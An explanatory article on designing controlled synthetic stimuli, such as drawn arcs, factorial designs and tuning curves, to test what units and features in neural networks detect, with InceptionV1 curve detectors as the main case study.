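# Controlled Synthetic Stimuli for Isolating What a Neural Network Feature Detects

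## Why test a network feature with artificial inputs?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the strengths of the connections between those layers, and no programmer decides what any particular part should compute. Interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what each part computes. One of their methods, borrowed from neuroscience, is to build inputs with known properties, change one property while holding the rest fixed, and record how a chosen part of the network responds. These inputs are called synthetic stimuli. Examples include an arc on a blank background, a computer-rendered dog's head, and a sentence written for the experiment.

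The smallest part of a network that researchers usually examine is a unit, which is either a single neuron or a channel (a set of neurons that apply the same weights at every position of an image). A unit's activation is the number it outputs for each input, or for each position in the input. People say that a unit fires when its activation is high. InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, has units in an early layer that fire at curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call these units curve detectors in *Zoom In*, and found them in every non-trivial vision network they examined carefully.

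BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns a sentence into 768 numbers at its final layer, one for each unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the model on 164,246 entries from the question site Quora and sorted them by the activation of unit 221. Near the top were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Judging from that list, unit 221 appears to detect song titles.

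"Feature" can mean either a property of the input or the part of the network that seems to represent it. That part need not be a single unit. Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues see no subtle quality that the three share. Many researchers therefore study directions. A layer's activations define a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted mix of units, and its activation on an input is the weighted sum of their activations.

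Probes and sparse autoencoders both supply such directions. To make a probe, the experimenter picks a property, collects the network's activations on inputs with and without it, and fits a simple classifier whose weights form the direction. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require picking a property. The method assumes that a layer has many more features than units, with only a few active at once. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a toy version with 3,200 feature vectors in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample. The SAE is a second model, trained to reconstruct each list of activations *h* as approximately *Wz* + *b*, where *z* is a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero and each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. A probe is named after the property the experimenter picked, though that name may be wrong, whereas somebody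 has to name an SAE feature after training, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

### What "this unit detects X" claims

Someone who says that a unit detects curves is claiming that it responds to curves and little else, and that changes of colour or brightness don't affect its response. They are also claiming that the curve itself causes the response, rather than something that tends to appear with curves.

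Saying that a unit "responds to curves" can mean that a curve is present whenever the unit fires, or that the unit fires whenever a curve is present. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a case, known as feature absorption, where the first is true but the second is not. A "math" feature stays off when the text is about algebra, because a narrower "algebra" feature is active in its place. A list of the inputs that most activate the "math" feature would not show this failure, since it would leave out the algebra text.

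Selectivity is how much more a feature responds to one property or value than to others. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, use a strict measure, which takes the weakest activation on any member of a category and subtracts the strongest activation on any non-member. If those are 0.7 and 0.2, the unit scores 0.5. A single non-member at 0.9 would lower the score to −0.2, regardless of the average activations.

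A unit is invariant to a property if its response stays the same when that property changes. Invariance differs from selectivity, since a unit could distinguish curves from straight lines perfectly and still fire only at black curves on white. A claim of invariance also has to name the property. For example, Olah and colleagues describe one InceptionV1 unit as a pose-invariant dog head detector, which doesn't specify whether its response changes with the dog's colour.

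A confound is a property that varies with the property of interest and could explain the response instead. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists some for the dog head: an ear, an eye, fur parting in a specific way, or something with no intrinsic relation to dogs that often appears near them. Olah thinks "correlation versus causation" understates the difficulty, because nobody knows the full range of things a unit might be computing, so an experimenter cannot just write down two hypotheses and design a test to distinguish them.

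### Clocks and curves

Unit 3b:379 is one of InceptionV1's curve detectors. Sort the ImageNet photographs by its activation and many of those at the top are clocks.

A unit that responds most strongly to photographs of round clocks may not be detecting clocks. Its activation is a single number for the whole patch of image that the unit covers, so we can't tell from it which part of the patch raised it. A round clock has a curved rim, numerals, hands, a ring of minute marks and, often, a pale face against a darker wall. A clock detector and a curve detector could both rank these photographs highest, and collecting more of them wouldn't help because they would fit both hypotheses equally well.

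To tell whether a unit detects curves or clocks, we need an image of a curve without a clock, or a clock without a curve. ImageNet may well contain both, such as a bicycle wheel or a square wall clock, but photographs of a wheel and a clock also differ in size, lighting, background and much else, and any of these differences could explain a drop in activation. Drawing an arc on a blank background removes them all. Unit 3b:379 fires strongly at bare arcs, so a clock isn't necessary to activate it.

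The numerals and minute marks might also add to the response. Olah and colleagues note that curve detectors respond slightly more when short perpendicular lines run along the curve, as minute marks do on a clock. The marks may partly explain where clocks rank. Another pair of drawings, showing the same arc with and without marks, would test this.

### Photographs, optimised images and drawings

Dataset examples are natural inputs chosen for the activation they produce. They show what a unit does in practice, at weak activations as well as strong ones, but they inherit every correlation in the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the Quora questions that most activated unit 221 in BERT were about songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters pulling things out of briefcases and pockets. Across 25 randomly chosen units and four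 collections of text, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit. They also agreed that there was a pattern in 27 of 33 lists for *random* directions, about the same rate as for the units, compared with 4 of 29 lists of random sentences. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a direction means the same thing outside the collection they came from.

The same problem arises in vision SAEs, because texture and colour tend to occupy the same patch of a bird. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5.6-Terra predict which of two unseen photographs would activate a feature more. For features of the vision model DINOv3 on bird photographs, it was right 66.3 per cent of the time after seeing the images that most activated the feature, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding images with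 low activation raised its accuracy to 73.0 per cent, so the contrast helped even though nobody had controlled what else differed between the two groups.

Feature visualization generates an image from random noise instead of using a dataset. The experimenter computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. *Feature Visualization* (2017) argues that this separates causes from things that merely accompany them, since whatever appears in the final image is there because it made the unit fire more. For curve detectors, the procedure reliably produces curves, which is already a fair answer to the clock question.

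An optimised picture mostly shows one extreme of what a feature responds to, and often only one facet. For unit 143 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4a, a single optimised picture contains eyes and downward-curving edges and looks like the top of a dog's head. Optimising for several dissimilar pictures produced some without eyes, which suggested that the unit responds to fur texture. The photographs that activate the unit include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. A picture of the maximum also doesn't show how fast the activation falls as a curve flattens.

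Another problem is that unconstrained optimisation produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit but resembles nothing. Researchers therefore penalise such patterns or restrict the search to more natural images, but *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases of their own. A strong enough constraint makes it unclear which parts of the image came from the unit.

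Optimised images also help people less than one might hope. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) reports that participants predicted activations with 82 per cent accuracy from optimised images and did better with natural images. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) set a harder task. Participants compared two versions of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place, and chose the one that would excite the unit more. They were right about 60 per cent of the time with no help, about 67 per cent with optimised images and about the same with photographs. These experiments test the participants as well as the images, because an image may contain what excites the unit without a person being able to tell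 which part it is.

Synthetic stimuli let the experimenter control what is in the picture. If two drawings differ in only one respect, that difference explains any change in activation. The experimenter also knows the radius and orientation of each drawn curve, whereas the curves in ImageNet have no such labels. However, synthetic stimuli only test the possibilities the experimenter thought of. A set of cat drawings, however varied, would never reveal that 4e:55 also fires at cars. Complex objects are also harder to produce than arcs, which are easy to draw. For a dog head, Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a 3D model from different angles. Finally, a unit's response to a bare arc may not carry over to photographs, which is a separate dispute.

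Olah and colleagues regard feature visualization and dataset examples together as quite a strong argument about what a unit does, even without drawings. That seems right for describing roughly what a unit responds to. But measuring how selective it is, or what it is invariant to and over what range, requires controlling the input.

### Too many images to try them all

Stimuli have to be chosen because there are far too many possible images to show a unit all of them. Li (2025) calculates in *Characterize neuronal responses to natural movies in the mouse superior colliculus* that there are 10^100 possible images of 10 by 10 pixels with 10 grey levels per pixel, which is 10^20 times the estimated number of atoms in the universe. For a colour monitor of 600 by 800 pixels, the number of possible images has more than three million digits.

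Any finding of selectivity therefore depends on which inputs were tested. Gale and colleagues give the example of a human neuron that responded selectively to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The experimenters had shown the patient about 100 images, and it was later estimated that between 50 and 150 other images would also have activated the cell. Gale and colleagues could test their own small networks on every pattern in the dataset, but not on all 2^500 possible patterns of 500 bits. They settled for all the data that one could reasonably expect the network to tell apart, and said that experimenters and reviewers must decide what counts as reasonable.

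Physiologists faced that choice long before image networks existed. Stephen Kuffler studied the retina with flashing spots of light. In the late 1950s, according to *Wider Than the Sky*, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, then postdocs in Kuffler's laboratory, tried light and dark spots on the visual cortex of cats, and the cells did not respond. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that in 1958, after several hours of recording from one cell, they slid a black dot into the instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun". Such cells turned out to respond to lines at particular angles. *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus* describes how Hubel and Wiesel went on to project light or dark bars onto a screen in front of the animal, at the size and contrast that suited the cell, and compared its responses at different orientations.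 With spots alone, they could not have distinguished a cell that does nothing from one that responds to a different stimulus.

Artificial networks are much easier to test than brains. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe recordings from brains as sparse, noisy and limited, and the neurons drift during the experiment. In a network, the experimenter can read every unit at once, on as many inputs as the computing budget allows, and return to the same units a year later. There are also fewer units to study. According to Olah's essay, early vision in InceptionV1 has only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with roughly 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain. A physiologist shows the same bar many times and averages the responses to reduce noise. Because a network has no recording noise, it gives the same number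 each time, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware, so one presentation is enough and even a tiny difference between two drawings is real.

When researchers can search every unit in a network, some units may seem to detect a property purely by chance. Hubel and Wiesel, who recorded one cell at a time, did not face this risk. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes it in searches through thousands of SAE features for ones that track a label. Suppose an experimenter makes four stimuli with a property and four without, then looks for features that rank all four with the property above all four without it. A feature that ranks the eight at random has a 1 in 70 chance of doing this. Among 10,000 such features, about 143 will pass with a perfect score, even if their activations are noise-free. Features found this way therefore need to be tested on a second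 set of stimuli that was not used in the search.

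## How is a controlled stimulus set designed and read?

Designing a controlled stimulus set starts with a claim specific enough to test. NIST's *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, lists the steps of an experiment in order: set the objectives, select the variables and their levels, then choose the design. Suppose the claim is that a curve detector fires at upward-bulging arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels, whatever their colour. Rival hypotheses might be that it fires at clocks, at any edge whether straight or curved, or at any boundary with dark above light. The experimenter writes down the activation that each hypothesis predicts for each planned drawing. If two hypotheses predict the same activation for every drawing, the set needs another drawing for which their predictions differ.

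These hypotheses all concern which inputs activate the unit and don't address how the network uses that activation. In a comparison of neuroscience and interpretability methods, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) warn that the activity of individual neurons is often not enough to explain how a system computes.

The experimenter also uses the hypotheses to choose which properties to vary. Radius and orientation are included because they are part of the claim, minute marks because they are part of the clock hypothesis, and colour because the claim is that it makes no difference. The experimenter then writes a renderer, a program that takes a value for each property and draws the image. For a language model, the experimenter instead writes a template, a sentence with slots to fill.

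Everything except the radius, such as position, line width and background, stays at one value. If the line is too thin to activate the unit, its activation will be zero for every drawing, whatever the radius. To avoid this, the experimenter can first adjust the line to suit the unit, as Hubel and Wiesel did with their bars, or repeat the whole set at several line widths and positions, which also shows whether the result depends on them.

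The range of values should extend past the point where the activation stops falling. If the activation is still rising at the largest radius, the peak could be anywhere beyond it. The step has to be narrower than the peak, since a unit that fires only between 10° and 30° would give zero at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, simulated noisy neurons to find out how finely to sample. For direction of movement, they recommend at least 45° steps with eight repeats or 22.5° steps with four, and adding angles helped much more than adding repeats. An artificial network needs no repeats, so all the computation can go into smaller steps. For a property like size, spacing the values by equal ratios often works better than spacing them by equal differences. Kanth and Ray (2024), in *Gamma Responses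 to Colored Natural Stimuli Can Be Predicted*, showed monkeys striped patterns in six sizes, each twice as large as the one before.

A channel gives one activation for each position in the image, so the experimenter has to decide which to record. The neuron centred on the drawing is usually the safest choice, because the maximum over all positions may come from the end of the line instead of the curve.

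Finally, the experimenter compares these activations with the unit's activations on natural data. Suppose the best arc gives 0.3, while many photographs take the unit above 30. The unit may respond differently to different arcs, but those differences cover about a hundredth of its range, and the photographs must contain something important that the arcs lack. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, ran this check on a network trained to predict the activity of mouse visual neurons from video. They showed it 88 clips of moving stripes, lines and dots and a 100-second natural video, and the two produced activations of similar size in every layer they studied. This is reassuring about the layers, but a claim about one unit needs the same comparison for that unit, because a layer can respond strongly to synthetic stimuli while the unit barely responds.

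### Tuning curves and selectivity indices

A tuning curve is a feature's activation plotted against the value of one stimulus property. Suppose a unit's activation is 10, 4, 2 and 4 for straight lines at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. The curve peaks at 0°, is lowest at the perpendicular angle, and never reaches zero.

To compare many units, researchers reduce each curve to a number. A common choice is the orientation selectivity index, where *r*(θ) is the activation at angle θ:

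OSI = |Σ *r*(θ)*e*^(i2θ)| / Σ *r*(θ)

The term *e*^(i2θ) is an arrow of length one that points at the angle 2θ. The formula stretches each arrow by the activation at that angle, joins the arrows end to end, and divides the distance from start to finish by the total activation. In the example, doubling the angles gives an arrow of length 10 pointing right, one of 4 pointing up, one of 2 pointing left and one of 4 pointing down. The up and down arrows cancel, which leaves a distance of 10 − 2 = 8. The activations add up to 20, so the index is 8/20 = 0.4. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally at all four angles and 1 for a unit that responds at only one of them.

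A line looks the same after half a turn, so the angles are doubled to make the arrows for 0° and 180° point the same way. Doubling also gives opposite arrows to perpendicular lines, which differ as much as two orientations can.

Rotating an arc by 180° turns an upward bulge into a downward one, so the arc looks the same only after 360° and the right term is *e*^(iθ), without the doubling. For example, a unit might give 10 for an arc bulging upwards, 5 for arcs bulging to either side and 0 for one bulging downwards. With *e*^(iθ), the sideways arrows cancel and the index is 10/20 = 0.5. With *e*^(i2θ), the arrows for up and down both point right and the two sideways arrows both point left. Each pair has a combined length of 10, so the index is 0 even though the unit distinguishes up from down.

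The direction of the summed arrow gives the preferred angle, once halved if the formula doubled the angles. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* uses both versions of the formula on responses to bars moving in eight directions. To test whether an index could have arisen by chance, the researchers shuffled the trial labels 100 times and recomputed the index each time. The same test works for a network if the experimenter draws each orientation at many positions and line widths and then shuffles the orientation labels.

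Indices from different papers may not be comparable. Mazurek and colleagues describe two others that use only the best response and the response at the perpendicular angle. Some researchers also subtract a baseline first, as *pyRMV* (2026), a paper on software for checking simulations against experiments, points out. Applied to the activations 10, 4, 2 and 4, these choices give:

| Index | No subtraction | After subtracting a baseline of 2 |
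|---|---|---|
| Summed arrows (OSI above) | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| (best − perpendicular) / best | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| (best − perpendicular) / (best + perpendicular) | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Mazurek and colleagues prefer the summed arrows because noise easily inflates the two-point indices. They simulated a neuron with no orientation selectivity, added noise, and got 0.58 from the index that divides by the best response. That index treats the angle with the highest response as the preferred one, so noise alone raises it above zero. The summed arrows gave a small value for the same neuron. In a network, drawing artifacts, such as how a line falls on the pixel grid, can inflate the two-point indices in the same way.

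All three indices are ratios, so activations of 0.010, 0.004, 0.002 and 0.004 score the same as 10, 4, 2 and 4. The indices also assume that activations are never negative, which is not true of most probes. A probe that gives 3, −1, −1 and −1 has a total of zero, so the OSI is undefined. Publishing the tuning curve with the index is safer.

### Curves and clocks in a 2×2 table

A tuning curve shows how activation changes with one property, but the clock problem involves two. If a unit's activation averages 8 on photographs with both a curve and a clock, and 1 on photographs with neither, the unit could be a curve detector, a clock detector, or a unit that fires only when both are present.

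A factorial design contains every combination of the chosen values. Two properties that can each be present or absent, such as curves and a clock, give four combinations, or cells. Photographs mostly supply the cells with both properties or neither, so the experimenter has to draw curves without a clock and a clock without curves. The clock can have a square face and Roman numerals, since I, V and X are made of straight lines, while numerals like 3, 6 and 8 have curves.

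The main effect of the curve is the change in activation from adding a curve, averaged over drawings with and without a clock:

curve effect = [(both − clock only) + (curve only − neither)] / 2

Swapping "curve" and "clock" gives the main effect of the clock. The interaction is the difference between what the curve adds when a clock is present and what it adds when there is no clock:

interaction = (both − clock only) − (curve only − neither)

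For a curve detector, adding a curve raises the activation from 1 to 8 with or without a clock, so the curve effect is 7 and the interaction is 0. For a unit that needs both a curve and a clock, adding a curve to a clock raises the activation by 7, but adding a curve to a blank drawing does nothing. The curve effect is the average of these two changes, (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, and the interaction is their difference, 7 − 0 = 7. The table also includes a unit for which either property is enough and a unit that adds the two.

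| Unit | Both | Curve only | Clock only | Neither | Curve effect | Clock effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detector | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock detector | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Needs both | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Either is enough | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −7 |
| Adds the two | 8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The two main effects add up to 7 in every row because, under the formulas, their sum equals the difference between "both" and "neither" whatever the activations. The photographs therefore establish the sum of the two effects but not the size of each.

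Main effects alone can also mislead. Both main effects are 3.5 for a unit that needs both factors, a unit for which either is enough, and a unit that adds the two, so only the interaction distinguishes them. For the unit that needs both, adding a curve changes the activation by 7 when the other factor is present and by 0 when it is absent, and the main effect of 3.5 is the average. With many stimuli in each cell, researchers can estimate the same quantities with a two-way analysis of variance, which is also a common test of whether a number unit is invariant to properties like dot size.

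*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) found a case of this in language models. Researchers build probes that separate a model's correct answers from its wrong ones, hoping that the resulting direction represents correctness. But a model's verdict on its own answers is usually right, so the direction might represent that verdict instead. Lu asked four models whether each of their answers was correct, then compared the correct answers that a model rejected with the wrong answers that it endorsed. A direction for correctness should rank the rejected correct answers higher, and a direction for the verdict should do the reverse. Lu fitted directions using only correctness labels, either on mathematics or on questions about film actors, and tested each on the other subject. In all eight comparisons, the directions favoured the endorsed wrong answers.

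Lu sorted answers the models had produced instead of constructing them, so the cells could differ in other ways. For example, wrong answers that were endorsed may come from different sorts of questions than right answers that were rejected. The result held when Lu controlled for answer length and likelihood, which makes it fairly convincing, although the cells may still differ in ways no one thought to control for.

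*Feature Integration Spaces* (2025) crossed formal or informal text with emotional or neutral text, and ranked SAE features by how much their activation varied across the four cells. This ranking can't distinguish a feature that responds to formality alone from one that needs both formality and emotion. With the activations in the table above, the variance is 12.25 for a unit that responds to one property and about 9.2 for a unit that needs both, so the second would rank lower. The paper went on to change the features and measure the effect on the model's output, but computing each feature's main effects and interaction would have been a more direct way to choose them.

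With three or more properties, "interaction" becomes ambiguous. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) crosses three levels each of format, persona and urgency in prompts for code-writing models, giving 27 conditions. It defines the three-way interaction as the result for the full combination, minus the baseline and the three changes measured separately. This would equal the interaction in the table if there were only two properties, but with three it also includes the interactions between each pair. It could therefore be large because format and persona interact, even if urgency makes no difference.

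### Changing one property at a time

Many experimenters skip the factorial design and start from one drawing, changing a single property each time. If that drawing is blank, this method fails for the unit that needs both a curve and a clock. Adding only a curve leaves the activation at 1, and so does adding a clock without curves, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that neither property matters.

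Starting from the round clock would work for this unit, since removing either property drops the activation from 8 to 1. But if either property were enough to activate a unit, its activation would stay at 8 after each removal, and again neither property would seem to matter. No starting point works for every unit, and the experimenter doesn't know in advance which kind of unit this is.

The choice of baseline affects experiments on whole networks as well. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained small language models with five optional changes to their design or training. Adding one of these, a gate on the output of the attention layers, to a model with none of the others reduced its prediction loss by 0.019, enough to recommend the gate if that had been the only test. But averaged over the 16 combinations that Sengupta tested, the gate increased the loss by 0.0018,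 which was within the noise.

Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, explains when changing one thing at a time is enough. Each stimulus can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each way that stimuli can vary. If the system is additive, its response to a combination is the sum of its responses to the parts, so one measurement on each axis determines everything else. This also works if the system adds the parts and then applies a fixed function to the total (a pointwise nonlinearity), but each axis needs a few measurements. In any other case, responses along the axes don't determine the responses to combinations.

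A unit in the first layer of a typical image network meets this condition exactly, because it computes a weighted sum of pixel values and then sets negative totals to zero. Units in later layers are not guaranteed to meet it. Even in the first layer, the axes are pixels or patterns of pixels. A property like radius is not such an axis, because doubling an arc's radius does not double any pixel's value.

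The exception for pointwise nonlinearities is narrower than it looks. Let *c* and *k* be the strength of the curve and the clock, with 1 meaning normal strength and 0 meaning absent. The following unit adds the two strengths and responds only when the total exceeds 1:

activation = 1 + 7 × max(0, *c* + *k* − 1)

It gives 8 for both and 1 for everything else, exactly like the unit that needs both. Victor's exception covers it, but an experimenter who only adds or removes a curve would never find out. It would take a stronger curve, for example one with twice the contrast, to reach *c* = 2 and raise the activation to 8 without a clock. Now take a unit that multiplies:

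activation = 1 + 7*ck*

This unit gives the same four activations in the 2×2 table, but its activation stays at 1 for every curve without a clock, however strong the curve is. Only stimuli that combine a curve with a clock can show what the unit does.

### The cost of testing every combination

The number of drawings needed to test every combination grows quickly with the number of properties. For five properties with ten levels each, varying one property at a time requires a baseline drawing and nine alternatives per property, or 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 drawings. A full factorial design, which tests every combination, requires 10⁵ = 100,000.

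Testing this many images is often practical for an image network, since ImageNet has more than a million photographs, but three more properties would raise the total to 100 million. Testing every combination was never practical for physiologists. Kanth and Ray used patterns with up to eight orientations, five stripe widths, six sizes and seven contrasts. Crossing them all would have taken 1,680 patterns, each repeated many times while a monkey kept its eyes on a dot.

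One solution is to cross only the pairs that seem likely to interact. Kanth and Ray crossed orientation with each of the other three properties, which took 116 patterns for one of their two monkeys. They arranged the responses for each pair in a grid and measured how well they could reproduce it by multiplying two tuning curves, one for each property. Their separability index is 1 when the product fits perfectly, and it averaged between 0.95 and 0.99 for these three pairs. They could therefore predict the response to a combination from the separate tuning curves. They recorded a rhythm in the activity of many cells in the visual cortex, so single units may not behave this way.

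A grid of activations can be separable and still show an interaction. Suppose a unit gives 1 for a blank drawing, 2 for minute marks, 4 for a curve and 8 for both. The curve multiplies the activation by 4 with or without marks, so the grid is an exact product. But the curve adds 3 without marks and 6 with them, so the interaction is 3. Taking logarithms of the activations would remove the interaction. Anyone who reports an interaction should therefore say whether they expected the effects to add or to multiply. Crossing properties in pairs also can't reveal a unit that needs three at once, unless the third happens to be present in the background of every drawing.

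Using fewer levels per property reduces the number of stimuli even more. Five properties with two levels each have only 32 combinations. An experimenter can use these to find which properties affect the feature's response, then measure finer tuning curves for those properties.

A fractional factorial design tests only a balanced selection of the combinations. Sengupta trained models with 16 of the 32 combinations of the five changes, those with an odd number of changes switched on. Such a design cannot separate certain effects from each other, a limitation called aliasing. Here, the measured effect of each change includes the interaction of the other four, and the measured interaction between any two changes includes the interaction of the other three. Repeating the runs doesn't separate these effects, so the experimenter has to assume that interactions among three or more changes are small.

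That assumption may be reasonable for training choices, but it is risky for network units, which may respond only to a specific combination of properties. For example, a unit's activation might rise by 7 when all five properties are present and otherwise stay the same. In the full design, each property appears in 16 drawings, only one of which triggers the increase, so each main effect is 7/16, or about 0.44. In the half with an odd number of properties, each property appears in only eight drawings, so the effect doubles to about 0.88. The other half doesn't include the drawing with all five properties, so the unit never responds.

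Sampling combinations at random avoids a fixed pattern of aliasing. If the experimenter draws 1,000 of the 100,000 combinations, each level of each property appears about 100 times and each pair of levels about 10 times, which is enough to estimate main effects and many pairwise interactions. For text, the wording can be one of the properties sampled. Random sampling works less well for more selective units. If a unit responds to three of the ten levels of every property, and only when all five are in range, about 2.4 of the 1,000 drawings will activate it. If it responds to a single combination, the chance that the sample includes it is 1 in 100. Victor makes the same point about testing the visual cortex with random noise, which works for simple cells near the retina but misses what cells in later areas respond to, because the noise almost never produces the right image. For such selective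 units, a good approach is to start with the photographs that activate the unit most and sample variations around them.

### Measures that disagree about the same unit

Researchers can disagree about how selective a unit is, even with identical activations, if they use different measures. Class-mean measures compare the average activation inside a category with the average outside it. Signal-detection measures treat every activation above a threshold as a detection and count the hits and false alarms.

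Suppose a unit's activation is 80 for one of ten arcs, 0 for the other nine, and 1 for each of ten straight lines. The mean is 8 for arcs and 1 for lines, so a common class-mean index, the difference between the means divided by their sum, is (8 − 1)/(8 + 1) = 0.78. This score makes the unit look like a curve detector, but nine of the ten arcs activate it less than any of the lines does.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found real units like this in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They recorded activations for 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. Of the 60 photographs that most activated unit fc6.1199, 59 showed monarch butterflies. The unit's class-mean index was 0.92, meaning that the average monarch activated it 24 times as much as the average of all other photographs. It counts as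 a monarch detector by both measures, but those 59 were only about 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarchs, and 72 monarchs didn't activate it at all. Gale and colleagues also found the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, and reported that over 99 per cent of the photographs above it showed something other than a monarch.

These results are compatible because butterflies are rare in ImageNet. A threshold that let through every butterfly and 10 per cent of the other photographs would pass 1,241 butterflies and about 72,000 other images. Those other images barely affect the class-mean index, because nearly 600,000 photographs gave an activation of exactly zero and pulled down the average for non-butterflies. They don't appear in the top 60 either, because they rank lower. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to something that is more common in pictures of monarch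 butterflies than elsewhere, and that calling it a butterfly detector is a mistake. That seems right, although it depends on what the detector is for. Someone who only needs to know what the strongest activations mean could safely use the top 60.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 measures to see which can distinguish a correct description of a unit from one that is too broad or too narrow. In their example, a "pets" unit fires at two dogs and a cat but not at a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The description "animal" gets a perfect score if we count only the images that activate the unit, since they all show animals. "Dog" also gets a perfect score if we test only dog images, since they all activate it. Dividing the number of images that fit the description *and* activate the unit by the number that do either gives 0.5 for "animal", 0.67 for "dog"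 and 1 for "pet". The names of these measures can be confusing, because the share of activating images that fit the description is called "precision" in Gale and colleagues' paper and "recall" in that of Oikarinen and colleagues.

To test the measures on a larger scale, Oikarinen and colleagues took a correct description and either randomly removed half of its labels or added enough random ones to double their number. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Five measures reliably did, including the correlation between activations and labels. Plain accuracy and the difference between class means were among those that failed, mostly because the property was rare and the many inputs without it dominated the score.

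The experimenter decides how common the property is in a synthetic set. If half the drawings contain a curve, nearly all the measures will work, but the results won't carry over to data in which curves are less common. Suppose a unit fires at 95 per cent of drawings with a curve and 5 per cent of those without. In the balanced set, 95 per cent of the drawings that activate it contain a curve. If only one image in a hundred had a curve and the unit behaved the same way, about 16 per cent of the images that activate it would contain one.

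## What did drawn curves reveal about curve detectors?

The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b (3b) are probably the most closely studied units in that network. In 2020, a team at OpenAI that included Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah spent months studying them, after estimating that it would take a week. Researchers disagreed at the time about whether units in a network detect recognisable properties. Most accepted that early layers contain edge detectors, but many doubted reports of units that detect eyes or cars. Curves are slightly more complex than edges, and they are easy to draw.

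### A grid of drawn curves

The team wrote a curve renderer with two parameters, orientation and curvature. These properties had seemed to matter most in the photographs that activated the units. Curvature is one divided by the radius, so a straight line has a curvature of zero. The team drew curves over a grid of orientations and curvatures and plotted each unit's activations as a heat map. Orientation varies across the map, and the curves get straighter towards the top.

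The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and their orientation and curvature resembled those in the unit's optimised image. Unit 3b:379 does not activate on 89 per cent of image patches, and its activations on the other 11 per cent are roughly exponential, so very high values are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution, where a value of 24 standard deviations would never occur in practice. A rough calculation from those two facts, counting the inactive patches as zero, predicts a value that high in about one patch in 570,000. ImageNet contains far more patches than that, so some photographs should activate the unit as strongly as the best drawings do. Such photographs are rare, though, so the bright part of the heat map describes the unit at activation levels it seldom reaches.

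The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii. Even a straight edge, which amounts to a curve of infinite radius, partly activated them within a narrow band of orientations. Drawing the shapes filled or in colour made little difference. Olah and colleagues observed that the units respond more strongly when the two sides of a curve are different colours. These findings can both hold if a unit responds more strongly to a change of colour at the boundary, regardless of which colours are involved.

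### Why the heat map is a triangle

The bright region on a curve detector's heat map is a triangle, narrow where the curves are nearly straight and wide where they are tight. The team attributes this shape to tighter curves containing more orientations. At the extremes, a circle contains every orientation, so rotating it changes nothing, and a straight line does not bend in any direction.

A simple model makes this precise. An arc of length *s* and radius *R* turns through *s*/*R* radians from one end to the other. Suppose a unit fires whenever some part of the arc runs within an angle *δ* of the unit's preferred direction *θ*₀. If *θ* is the direction of the arc at its midpoint, the unit fires when

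|*θ* − *θ*₀| ≤ *δ* + *s*/(2*R*)

The range of orientations that activate the unit is therefore 2*δ* + *s*/*R*, which grows in proportion to curvature. Plotted against curvature, its edges are two straight lines that spread apart as the curves tighten. For arcs 60 pixels long and a *δ* of 10°, the model gives:

| Radius in pixels | Angle the arc turns through | Orientations that activate the unit | Selectivity index |
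|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 14° | 34° | 0.99 |
| 60 | 57° | 77° | 0.93 |
| 30 | 115° | 135° | 0.79 |

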